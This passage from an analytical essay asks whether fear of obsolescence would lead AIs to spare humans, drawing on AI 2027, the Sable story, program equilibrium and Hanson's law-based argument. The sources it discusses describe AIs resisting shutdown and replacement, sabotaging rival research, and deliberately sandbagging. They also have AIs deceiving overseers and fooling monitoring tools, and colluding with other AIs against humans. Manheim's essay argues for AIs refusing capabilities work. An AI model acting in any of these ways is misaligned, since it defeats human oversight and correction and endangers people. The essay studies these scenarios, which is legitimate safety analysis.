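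Testing his prediction would require an AI that could do this research, was free to decline and knew of the danger to itself. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges near-future systems of this kind to decline the work. He argues that a company's models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model as soon as it has a better one. He admits that present systems lack the agency to act on this argument. Companies could also keep retraining or punishing a model that refused until it did the work.

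One reader of Manheim's essay reported that in a tabletop exercise, the people playing misaligned AIs basically refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences that would result. The exercise is weak evidence about AIs, since it only shows what people expect an AI to do, but Salib's reasoning evidently comes naturally to people playing one.

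### Which AIs would be afraid?

Critics of Salib's argument object that some AIs would have much less to fear than others. An AI that wanted only paperclips might fairly easily check that its successor wanted the same thing. An AI with something like human values would have far more to check, so it would have to be more cautious. The dangerous AIs would then improve themselves while the humane ones held back. This would also weaken the obsolescence argument, since the AIs it is meant to restrain, those that don't already care about humans, would be the least afraid of being superseded.

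The strength of this objection depends on the AI's design. If an AI stores its goal as an explicit formula, a short formula is easier to copy and check than a long one. A trained network has no such formula, even if its goal can be stated briefly in English. The main difficulty may be passing on any goal at all, and an AI that could do that might pass on a complicated goal nearly as well as a simple one.

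Critics also say that an AI could run faster or on more processors with little risk to its goals. Salib, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, mostly accepts this. He replied that the safer improvements are less likely to transform what an AI can do, and suggested that "self-improvement" should mean something like changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. But this definition makes his conclusion much less surprising, since an AI that wants to keep its goals will avoid changes that might alter them. It could still become dangerous through the changes that the definition leaves out. For example, a human-level AI running a thousand times faster on a million machines might be able to overpower humans without building anything it needed to fear.

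Competition could also lead to a successor being built. Even if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build one, the last may do so because it is reckless or wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than humans do. They might show one another their code, or predict one another's plans if they were copies. There might also be very few AIs able to improve themselves, and the first would not need to coordinate with any others.

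Salib also suggests that the race among human developers may not be a true arms race, and the same reasoning would apply to AIs. In the standard model of an arms race, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. But if an unaligned successor threatens its own maker, nobody gains by building one while everyone else holds back. Each AI would build only if it expected others to. This is a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes, since either everybody builds or nobody does. The AIs would need to trust each other enough to reach the outcome where nobody builds.

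Another reader of Manheim's essay doubted that they would manage it. An AI might reason, as human developers do, that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead. Its training would also favour convenient beliefs, such as that its present alignment techniques will probably work on its successor. A third reader answered that humans are rushing ahead largely because they are unsure how great the danger is, and that more capable AIs would be surer. Even if so, an AI that knew the danger was real would still need to know what its rivals would do.

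### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI that is afraid of improving itself and takes over the world anyway. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights and starts running in secret on 2,000 processors. Sable then tries to improve itself and discovers its own alignment problem. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them too.

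Salib expects an AI to pause at this point, and Sable does stop trying to improve itself, but it uses the time to gain power. It replaces the weights of Galvanic's next small model with its own design, so it is soon running all over the world. After about five months, its main worry is that somebody else will build a rival. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals and has subtle flaws introduced into chips. It still can't reach some military laboratories, so it decides to cripple humanity as a whole.

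Sable needs a virus to do this, so it builds another AI to design one. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with a video version, quotes the passage. Sable has been experimenting with versions of itself that are smarter in narrow domains, "while being lobotomized so as to follow orders", and one of them specialises in biomedicine. Sable can't align a successor, so it builds one with limited abilities that will obey. In Gans's terms, the specialist is a research AI that its maker can safely control, yet its research gives Sable power over humanity.

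The virus gives people cancer, and only Sable's small model can work out the individual cures, so Sable can choose whom to save. It still needs people to run its infrastructure, so it keeps some alive while robots gradually take over the work. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it understands its own mind well enough to write a better version that keeps its memories and preferences. It improves itself repeatedly until it is a superintelligence with no more use for humans. This fits the claim in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", because Sable waits only until it can do so safely.

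The story is fiction, and SuperSummary notes that Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the ending as a prediction, so it isn't evidence of how likely these events are. It does show a gap in Salib's table. Sable recognizes the risk first, then becomes able to alter itself, and solves alignment last. Salib considers this order the most likely and rates its danger as low, but his rating assumes that humans will be secure while the AI waits. Sable gains a fourth ability, overpowering humans, before it can align a successor, and the table doesn't include that ability. Salib does warn elsewhere that an AI could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic without improving itself.

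Sable has much to fear from being superseded, yet it never considers treating humans well to earn mercy from its future rivals. The obvious reason is that those rivals don't exist yet, and preventing them from existing is far more reliable than trying to impress them.

### Stopping progress instead of sparing the weak

An AI that can't align its successors is in many ways the kind of AI that the obsolescence argument requires. If it builds a successor, its exposure p and its loss L are both high. But it can avoid this danger by not building one, an option the argument doesn't account for.

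Suppose that a successor would have an even chance of escaping the AI's control, and that the AI would then lose 80 percent of what it values unless the successor spared it. Suppose also that the successor would spare a maker with a good record one time in a hundred, and would never spare a maker without one. If keeping the norm means giving up a thousandth of what the AI values, its options are worth:

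- **Build the successor and ignore the norm:** 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6
- **Build the successor and keep the norm:** 1 − 0.001 − 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.603
- **Stay as it is:** 1 − h, where h is the share of what it values that it gives up by not having a more capable successor

If the AI is going to build the successor, it should keep the norm. But it will do better not to build one unless h is more than about 0.4. An AI with modest goals would give up much less than that by not building a successor. An AI that wanted to fill the Galaxy with paperclips and couldn't leave the Earth without a cleverer successor might give up nearly everything, so it might build one despite the risk and keep the norm as a small insurance policy.

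However, even a very ambitious AI might prefer to wait. If it expected to solve alignment eventually, a pause would only delay its plans. A three-year delay like Sable's would matter very little to an AI with plans for the next billion years, provided that nobody overtook it in the meantime.

That proviso is a problem for humans, because an AI that stops its own research is still exposed to whatever humans and other AIs might build, and so has a reason to stop them as well. Salib says that AIs might do this by contaminating research teams' data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He presents this as hopeful, since AIs might prevent humans from destroying themselves with superintelligent AI.

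Salib gives AIs a second motive to oppose their successors, which is less hopeful because humans don't share it. When humans develop a better model, they are likely to stop spending resources on the old one. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to sabotage its replacement even if the replacement was safe for humans. It might have even more reason if the replacement was better aligned with humans, because such a system would be less likely to share the old AI's goals. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* describes this outcome, in which a capable misaligned system resists correction and prevents its own replacement, as an alignment failure that might be irreversible.

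How badly humans would fare depends on how the AI stopped them from building a rival. Quiet sabotage of a few laboratories would leave most people unharmed, and might give them more time to solve alignment. But the AI would have to continue the sabotage for as long as anyone could build a rival. A reader of Manheim's essay argued that an AI that wanted to be alive in 10,000 years would have to end all research that might lead to a misaligned superintelligence, and prevent humans from ever shutting it down in retaliation. The reader concluded that this roughly amounted to taking over the world, perhaps with some humans kept as "carefully surveilled slaves".

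The same reader suggested an alternative closer to the obsolescence argument. An AI too weak to take over could accept that humans will shut it down, help them prevent a misaligned superintelligence, and hope that they revive it one day out of gratitude. Each model would secretly pass the plan to the next and leave a record of its part, so that people could later work out which models had helped them. The AI would trust humans because it knows what they are like and at least some of them are sentimental and return favours, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might well see no point in doing so.

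This gives an AI a selfish reason to protect humans. It is easier to see why the AI would be rewarded than under Good's Meta-Golden Rule, because the AI would be helping the same species it expected to help it later. But the AI would have to expect humans to remain in charge. The plan also needs a model that is capable enough to stop AI research but not to take over the world, since a model that could take over would no longer need anyone to revive it.

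## Rivals that build a common successor: the AI 2027 scenario

An AI that can align its successors can build them safely, but an AI built by a rival may still supersede it. If the rival can also align successors, the two can design one that serves them both. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an AI called Agent-4 secretly builds a successor that works for it. Later, American and Chinese AIs settle their rivalry by building a joint successor, Consensus-1.

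Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 as a forecast in story form. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still called the job "an impossible task". They thought 2027 was the most likely year for the main events, though their median estimates were somewhat later. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The story describes a bargain between AIs in enough detail for readers to check whether it would work, though it can't show that AIs will behave this way.

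### Agent-4 builds a loyal successor

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 to do its AI research. OpenBrain wants the next model, Agent-5, to follow a written set of goals and rules called the Spec. But Agent-4 has developed different goals in training, which are roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

At first Agent-4 knows no more than humans do about how to give an AI particular goals, but it has 300,000 copies that think at 60 times human speed. It can do most of the work openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes much the same research as aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. It also deliberately does a poor job on research that might lead OpenBrain to replace it.

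Agent-4's goals are conflicting urges, like a person's, and it can't tell which of them it really wants to pass on. It therefore gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. This avoids the difficulty of writing down an AI's goals, because Agent-4 can keep working out what it wants while Agent-5 protects it.

Agent-5 soon becomes powerful enough to destroy Agent-4, but it would protect Agent-4 no matter how badly Agent-4 had treated humans. The responsiveness d is therefore close to zero, and Agent-4 does not need to spare the weak to earn Agent-5's mercy.

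The scenario may make this look easier than it would be. By mid-2028, the copies of Agent-5 have been through the equivalent of a century in six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark in a note that institutions can rise and fall and new ideologies can spread in that time, yet Agent-5 stays loyal. Its goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 is also open to misunderstanding. An Agent-5 that locked Agent-4's weights in a vault for ever could claim to have achieved it.

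Humans can also stop the plan. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. In the slowdown ending, researchers cut the link between the copies of Agent-4, question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it planned to use to align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a more transparent series of models.

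### Two versions of Consensus-1

In the race ending, China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, has different goals from both Agent-5 and its own makers. Each AI urges its government to build weapons against the other country. The two AIs then propose peace, on condition that both governments replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposedly meant to help America and China flourish but actually combines the two AIs' goals.

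In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's new models lead to Safer-4, which does what its American overseers want. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer for its help. Safer-4 and America are the stronger side, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce this treaty even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

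| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, which serves its American overseers, and DeepCent-2 |
| What Consensus-1 does | Pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals | Enforces a treaty between them |
| What happens to humans | They enjoy cures and a luxurious basic income until 2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | They survive, poverty ends and people settle the solar system, but a very small group controls the AIs |

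The race version of Consensus-1 is a successor aligned with both of its predecessors. The slowdown version mainly serves to hold both sides to the treaty, whatever they may later want.

DeepCent-2 begins the negotiations by betraying the people it is supposed to serve. If strong agents rewarded kindness to the weak, this betrayal should count against DeepCent-2. But Safer-4 offers it a share based on power, and DeepCent-2 would help to overthrow the Chinese government for "an extra few percent of resources". Its betrayal does not reduce its share and may even increase it.

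### Why rivals would merge

The idea of merging AIs is much older than the scenario. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this, but makes it harder to ensure that the people who run the company serve its owners. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third AI to act for both. If they could choose its goals, it would have no interests of its own to put before theirs.

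Scott Alexander, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, imagined a meeting between two AIs, one from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one from Andromeda that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. LessWrong's entry on *Values handshakes* quotes his reasons why they might prefer not to fight. Either could lose everything, both would have to spend resources on weapons, and even the winner might end up badly weakened.

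A merger would go roughly like this:

1. The AIs agree how much each one's goals will count.
2. They design the new agent together, and each checks the whole design.
3. They hand over their computers, factories and weapons in matching stages.
4. Once the new agent holds most of the power, neither of the old ones can take its share back by force.

### Dividing the world 60 to 40

Suppose AI A holds 60 percent of the power and AI B holds 40 percent, and that these are also their chances of winning a war. The winner would take everything, but the war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, a war is worth:

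- **to A:** 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- **to B:** 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

War is worth 48 percent to A and 32 percent to B, or 80 percent together, so peace leaves another 20 percent to share. Each does better with any deal that gives it more than it would get from war. If they split the extra 20 percent equally, A gets 58 percent and B gets 42. If they split it in proportion to their power, A gets 60 percent and B gets 40.

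They can't simply write these numbers into the new agent's goal as weights. Suppose it maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, and each product used the same amount of metal. It would make only paperclips, because each one scores more, and B would get nothing. The AIs could instead fix the share of resources that goes to each product, or give each product diminishing returns. For example, if x is the share used for paperclips, the agent could maximise

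0.6 × ln(x) + 0.4 × ln(1 − x)

This is highest when 0.6 ÷ x equals 0.4 ÷ (1 − x), which makes x exactly 0.6.

Both sides can do even better if they want different things. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so it can give the planet to Safer-4 and lose almost nothing.

By this stage, humans have very little power. If they can neither win a war nor damage what A and B are dividing, the two AIs can leave them out and still have 100 percent to share. Giving humans 1 percent would mean taking it from A or B, and neither would get anything in return. Humans therefore get no weight, even though they could lose everything. An outdated AI too weak to block the deal would get no weight either.

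Humans would get something if they could still do harm. If they could destroy 5 percent of the resources, it would be worth it for the AIs to offer them up to 5 percent not to. In the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup by the end of 2027, but holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". Humans have something to bargain with at that point, but no longer do when the AIs make their deal in 2029.

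Humans would also get something if one of the bargainers cared about them. Suppose A values each of the first five percentage points that go to humans twice as much as a point of its own. A will then give humans 5 of its 60 points, and B has no reason to object because it still has its 40. This is roughly how humans survive in the slowdown ending, because Safer-4 bargains on behalf of its American overseers, which it can do without fearing that it will be superseded.

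The calculation assumes that A and B agree on each side's chance of winning a war. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance and B thinks it has a 50 percent chance, A expects 0.64 from fighting and B expects 0.40. These total more than 1, so no split can satisfy both. AIs might be better than governments at settling such disagreements by sharing evidence, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its weaknesses.

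### Programs that read each other

Even when a deal is better than war for both sides, each may do better by cheating while the other complies. Tennenholtz's 2004 theory of program equilibrium shows how agents might avoid this if they could read each other's source code. In his model, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program reads the other before it acts.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, they each get 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), versions of this program date back to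 1984.

CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs like CliqueBot will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of two communities that fail to cooperate because they write slightly different versions.

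FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to need each other's decision first, but Löb's theorem, which stopped a builder from trusting its successor, solves the problem here. Let S be the statement that both cooperate, and suppose both programs search for proofs in the theory T:

1. If T proves S, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate.
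2. Each then cooperates, so S is true.
3. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves S.
5. Both FairBots can find this proof, and they cooperate.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends this to programs with limited computing time. The two programs don't have to be identical, as long as both follow a certain principle of fairness.

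A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the move it makes. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each is given a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5 percent, the chain ends after 20 programs on average. With three players, each program would simulate both of the others 95 percent of the time. Each simulation would then start an average of 1.9 more, and the number could grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* compares this growth to a hydra.

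None of these methods works well for today's neural networks. Two companies' models have different weights, so they would fail CliqueBot's test. Nobody can prove from billions of weights how a model will behave in a negotiation, so a FairBot would be unlikely to find the proof it needs. One could simulate the other model, but the simulated model might behave differently if it recognised the test. Even a perfect reading of the weights wouldn't show that the other side was running them.

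In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* found only one published work on machine learning in program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says the theory still faces "significant practical hurdles" and proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An approximate reading may be good enough for small, repeated deals, but an AI about to give up all its weapons would want a more accurate one.

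The scenario avoids much of this problem by having Agent-4 learn how its own mind works and rewrite much of itself as readable code, which becomes Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that nobody can yet build a superintelligence that reliably carries out a treaty. They expect building one to be easy once someone solves alignment for superintelligences, because anyone who can make an AI follow a Spec can also make it follow a treaty.

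### Would either side cheat?

The story has two examples of how checks can fail. Agent-5 builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, but then falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. In the slowdown ending, China uses older models to run a set of tests on DeepCent-2, and the results indicate that it is aligned. American diplomats suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests.

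These tricks work on humans and weaker models, but an AI of similar ability would be harder to fool. The two AIs may not be equally able, though. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by the middle of that year. The weaker AI is more at risk from a hidden flaw in the joint design and less likely to find it.

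B doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose B would get 40 percent under an honest merger and nothing if A had hidden a flaw in the design. War is worth 32 percent to B, so B should accept the merger if it is more than 80 percent sure that A hasn't hidden a flaw. If A offered 50 percent, B would need to be only 64 percent sure. Weak verification may be enough when the alternative is a ruinous war.

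Either side might also break the treaty partway through the handover. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a side that does so when the countries have replaced 30 percent of their chips. It would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as everything on the other side. In the 60–40 example, A would have 42 units of power left against 58, and B would have 28 against 72. A loses its majority once the countries have replaced just over a sixth of the chips. The dangerous period for B is therefore the beginning, when A is still strong enough to win and may have learned something useful about B. Replacing the most important chips first would shorten this period.

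A hidden reserve is harder to rule out. *AI 2027* acknowledges that both sides could easily hide data centres, but most of their infrastructure would soon be running treaty-abiding AIs with a duty to find any hidden sites. Suppose B could gain 2 percent of the world's resources by hiding a reserve, but would lose its whole 40 percent if Consensus-1 found it. B would gain on average from hiding the reserve only if the chance of discovery were below about 4.8 percent.

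However, a reserve might be worth much more than 2 percent as insurance against a faulty Consensus-1, and both sides would want one. It might also hold something that doesn't need a large army, such as a biological weapon or a means of corrupting Consensus-1's code. The treaty is safest if Consensus-1 can search everywhere, but that would give it even more power over the AIs that built it.

Later upgrades are a greater weakness. A chip that runs only approved AIs prevents a secret replacement, but Consensus-1 will eventually need to improve itself or approve something better. It then faces the same risks as any AI that changes itself, and a small shift in its goals could also favour one parent over the other. If it began to count staples as paperclips, for example, B might lose resources without anyone breaking the agreement. The parents could demand a veto over upgrades, but they would have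 to remain capable enough to understand them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI keeps evolving after the treaty, so the treaty's enforcer has to keep up with at least one of the parties it polices.

A merger could also conflict with human control. If developers can retrain A whenever they like, B can't rely on A's promises. Consensus-1 solves this by upholding the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining, so even the Americans in the slowdown ending can't back out of it.

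### From several powers to one

Before a merger, A and B are the kind of agents the obsolescence argument is about. B has a 60 percent chance of losing a war to an AI it doesn't control. If a record of sparing the weak raised B's chance of mercy after a defeat by one percentage point, the record would be worth at most 0.6 percent of what B could hope for. Merging raises B's expected share from 32 to 40 percent. B could merge and also spare the weak, but a good record adds very little once B has a reliable agreement.

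B still has a small reason to spare humans if the agreement might fail. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that A cheats, and that B's record would again raise B's chance of mercy by one percentage point. With B's 40 percent at stake, the record is worth 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.0004. That would justify sparing humans if B gave up only a millionth of what it values by doing so, but not if it gave up a thousandth. An AI worried about cheating would probably care more whether its partner had kept its agreements than whether it had been kind to anyone weaker.

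With more than two AIs, some might be left out of the deal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a race in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. If three AIs are equally strong and any two can overpower the third, two of them might merge and take everything. But the excluded AI could offer one of them a larger share to change sides, and the newly abandoned AI could then do the same. All three might agree never to exclude one another, to avoid endless betrayals. That would be a kind of protective norm, but the AIs would have no reason to extend it to anyone who couldn't help form a winning pair.

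An AI that expects to fall behind should therefore make its deal early, while it can still threaten to fight. DeepCent-2 secures a permanent share this way, although it is the weaker party, but the agreement protects no one else. A world with several powerful AIs may also last only briefly. In the race ending, little more than a year passes between DeepCent-2's first understanding with Agent-5 and the arrival of Consensus-1, which has no rival. If Consensus-1 can keep its supremacy, it has no more reason to fear being superseded than any other singleton. Rivalry might have given the AIs a selfish reason to spare humans, but it would last only if merging proved too difficult or risky and the AIs had to keep living alongside one another under shared laws.

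## Many competing AIs under common law: Hanson's picture

Rivals that can't or won't merge must coexist, usually under shared laws. The obsolescence argument fits this case best. Many AIs of similar strength compete, and none stays ahead for good because newer ones keep overtaking them. Most of the systems that overtake a given AI come from other makers, so it has little control over their goals. Its exposure p is close to 1, and neither supremacy nor a loyal successor will protect it.

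Robin Hanson has argued for years that humans could live safely among many competing AIs bound by the same laws as humans. The AIs would leave human property alone because those laws also protect their own property, and they would need that protection once faster AIs overtook them.

### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson made the case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want a place that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept predators in check, and few would choose based on a survey of its people's values. Someone retiring would care less about whether their skills were useful, but just as much about protection from predators.

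Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell but able to live on what they own. He thinks they could prosper for a long time if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Robots could drop a special law for humans with little harm to themselves, but dropping a law that also protects their own factories would be harder. Hanson repeated this advice in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, and also urged people to make less of the distinction between "them" and "us".

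In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson writes that most working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their possessions, and that economists don't think kindness is the main thing that stops them. He argues that people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval. Anyone who starts a "grabby" revolution should also fear that it will "smooth the way for sequel revolutions" in which they may be the targets.

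This last point is the obsolescence argument applied to law. Workers have an unusually good reason to accept it, because nearly all of them expect to retire. An AI that has saved some money and expects newer models to take its work is in much the same position.

Property law protects only those who have property. Hanson divides the world into three groups: the AIs, those who own AIs or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need, and everyone else. Almost everybody today is in the third group. If AIs took over the economy suddenly, this group would lose most of its wealth, including the ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. So even if the obsolescence argument succeeds completely, many humans could be left with no property for AIs to respect. Hanson suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if robots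 suddenly take most jobs.

AIs have a stake in the law only if it lets them own things. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving them property and contract rights, so that they and humans can make small, repeated deals. Peace would then benefit both sides by keeping a valuable trade going. This is a separate argument, because the AI would be protecting its trading partners, and it works only while humans have something to sell.

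*The case for AI property rights* credits Hanson's 2009 post but starts from the point where human labour is worthless. Its author, Guive Assadi, works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In his scenario, humans live entirely on their investments and AIs want nothing from them. The AIs still don't rob humans, because each AI would wonder whether it might be robbed next.

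### One winner or many?

None of this works if one AI gets far ahead of all the others. Hanson debated this possibility with Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky expected that a small team might build an AI able to rewrite its own code, and that this "brain in a box in a basement" could soon outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was unlikely, but likely enough that somebody should work on it.

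Hanson compared the idea to an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to improve its tools in private until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers would make possible, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thinks this is because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

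Hanson also thinks it has become harder for one group to take everything. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, but farming spread about half by farmers taking new territory and half by neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from starting the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects wrote most of their own code and borrowed little from each other, so they looked more like separate species than like firms in an economy. Today's leading models are only a short way ahead of their rivals, which fits Hanson's view better, but this is weak evidence about what will happen once AIs do most of the research.

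Assadi puts the chance of a runaway acceleration from software alone at 5 to 10 percent. The chance depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress keeps accelerating. He thinks past data make that about 50 percent likely, but the past gains came while computing power and data were also growing. In a sudden acceleration, the stock of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce all their own data, so he lowers his estimate.

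### Why the strong might keep obeying

Hanson said little in 2009 about why AIs would uphold a law they had the power to overturn. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, supplied an explanation in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*. She treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Two things could hold that commitment together, even among AIs with no sympathy for anyone:

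- **Punishment.** Someone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before anyone reports the plan. Each recruit risks punishment for joining, and even for keeping quiet.
- **Precedent.** After one successful robbery, everyone expects the next attempt to attract more support. The robbers now belong to a smaller group with a record of pillage, and many of them should expect to be in the next minority.

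Only the concern about precedent depends on being superseded, and it is weak on its own. Suppose 1,000 equally strong AIs, all certain to be overtaken eventually, consider taking everything humans own. Each would gain 1 percent of what it values, but the precedent would raise by 10 percentage points the chance that stronger AIs later rob it of 80 percent. As a group they should refrain, because each would lose an expected 8 percent to gain 1 percent.

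An individual AI has less reason to stay out of the robbery than the group does. Suppose its choice has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the robbery goes ahead. Staying out then lowers its later risk by only 0.01 percentage points, which is worth 0.008 percent of what it values, but it gives up the 1 percent it would gain by joining. The responsiveness d is 0.1 for the group and 0.0001 for each member, so every member would join.

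Punishment solves this problem. If joining carries an expected penalty of more than 1 percent, each AI does better by staying out. AIs that fear being overtaken share a reason to want the law, and the threat of punishment gives each of them a reason to obey it. Leaders are an exception because a plot may well fail without them, so Hanson's warning about sequels applies best to those who would start a revolution.

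Grace doubts that the safety of retirees is good evidence for this, because people also feel sympathy for the old. Groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities, are a better test. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

Assadi cites Russia as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of the country's land and factories, he says, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Confiscation explains only part of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war. And the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who did the work, whereas humans living on their investments would produce nothing. Robbing those humans would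 disrupt the economy only if it frightened the AIs that did the work.

### Who would be next?

In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi imagines three generations of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If B and C rob the humans, the A systems will see that they could be next. Daniel Filan suggests that they might not be, because the AIs could spare everyone who still did some useful work, however little.

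Assadi answered that the A systems will one day be useless too, owning property and doing no work, like the humans. A rule that lets the strong liquidate the useless would then threaten them as well. AIs could avoid this risk if they could always upgrade themselves to stay useful, but Assadi asks why humans couldn't do the same. Filan thinks designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

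Filan also pointed out that humans already have a chance to act on this argument and mostly don't. They kill pigs, even though they may soon depend on the mercy of AIs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about the argument, while AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. But Filan's impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk.

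This is only a podcast host's impression of his acquaintances, and they may doubt that a future AI would care what they ate. But an AI might likewise doubt that its successors would care about its record. Understanding the argument is evidently not enough to make most people act on it.

### Robbing humans without general disorder

AIs might be able to exclude humans from the law while keeping it for themselves. The post *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that many AIs might respect one another's property, much as countries keep to international law because war would be worse for them, but it argues that humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements".

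Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate that well. Even perfectly rational agents fail to reach bargains when they have reasons to hide information or can't bind their future selves, and he thinks shared source code and jointly built enforcers would not fully solve this. He also argues that a gap in sophistication doesn't by itself lead to robbery. For example, Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property.

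The ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon is much weaker than the state and everyone else who would enforce the law against it. If nearly all of those enforcers were AIs, his human descendants would be safe only while most of those AIs still wanted the law to protect humans.

Grace notes that AIs might stop wanting to spare humans if the line between victims and everyone else is clean enough. A robbery may then look like "a special case, a good stopping point on a slippery slope", and AIs could take everything from humans while remaining confident that nobody would rob an AI. In that case the responsiveness d would be close to zero, because sparing humans would not make an outdated machine any safer.

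Some of Assadi's own examples suggest that a legal system can survive this. He regards the British seizure of Tasmania in the nineteenth century as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the expropriator, and British property law survived it. He argues that the American government harmed itself by breaking its treaties with the Cherokees, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, which worsened costly wars. But white settlers did not conclude that the government would take their farms next.

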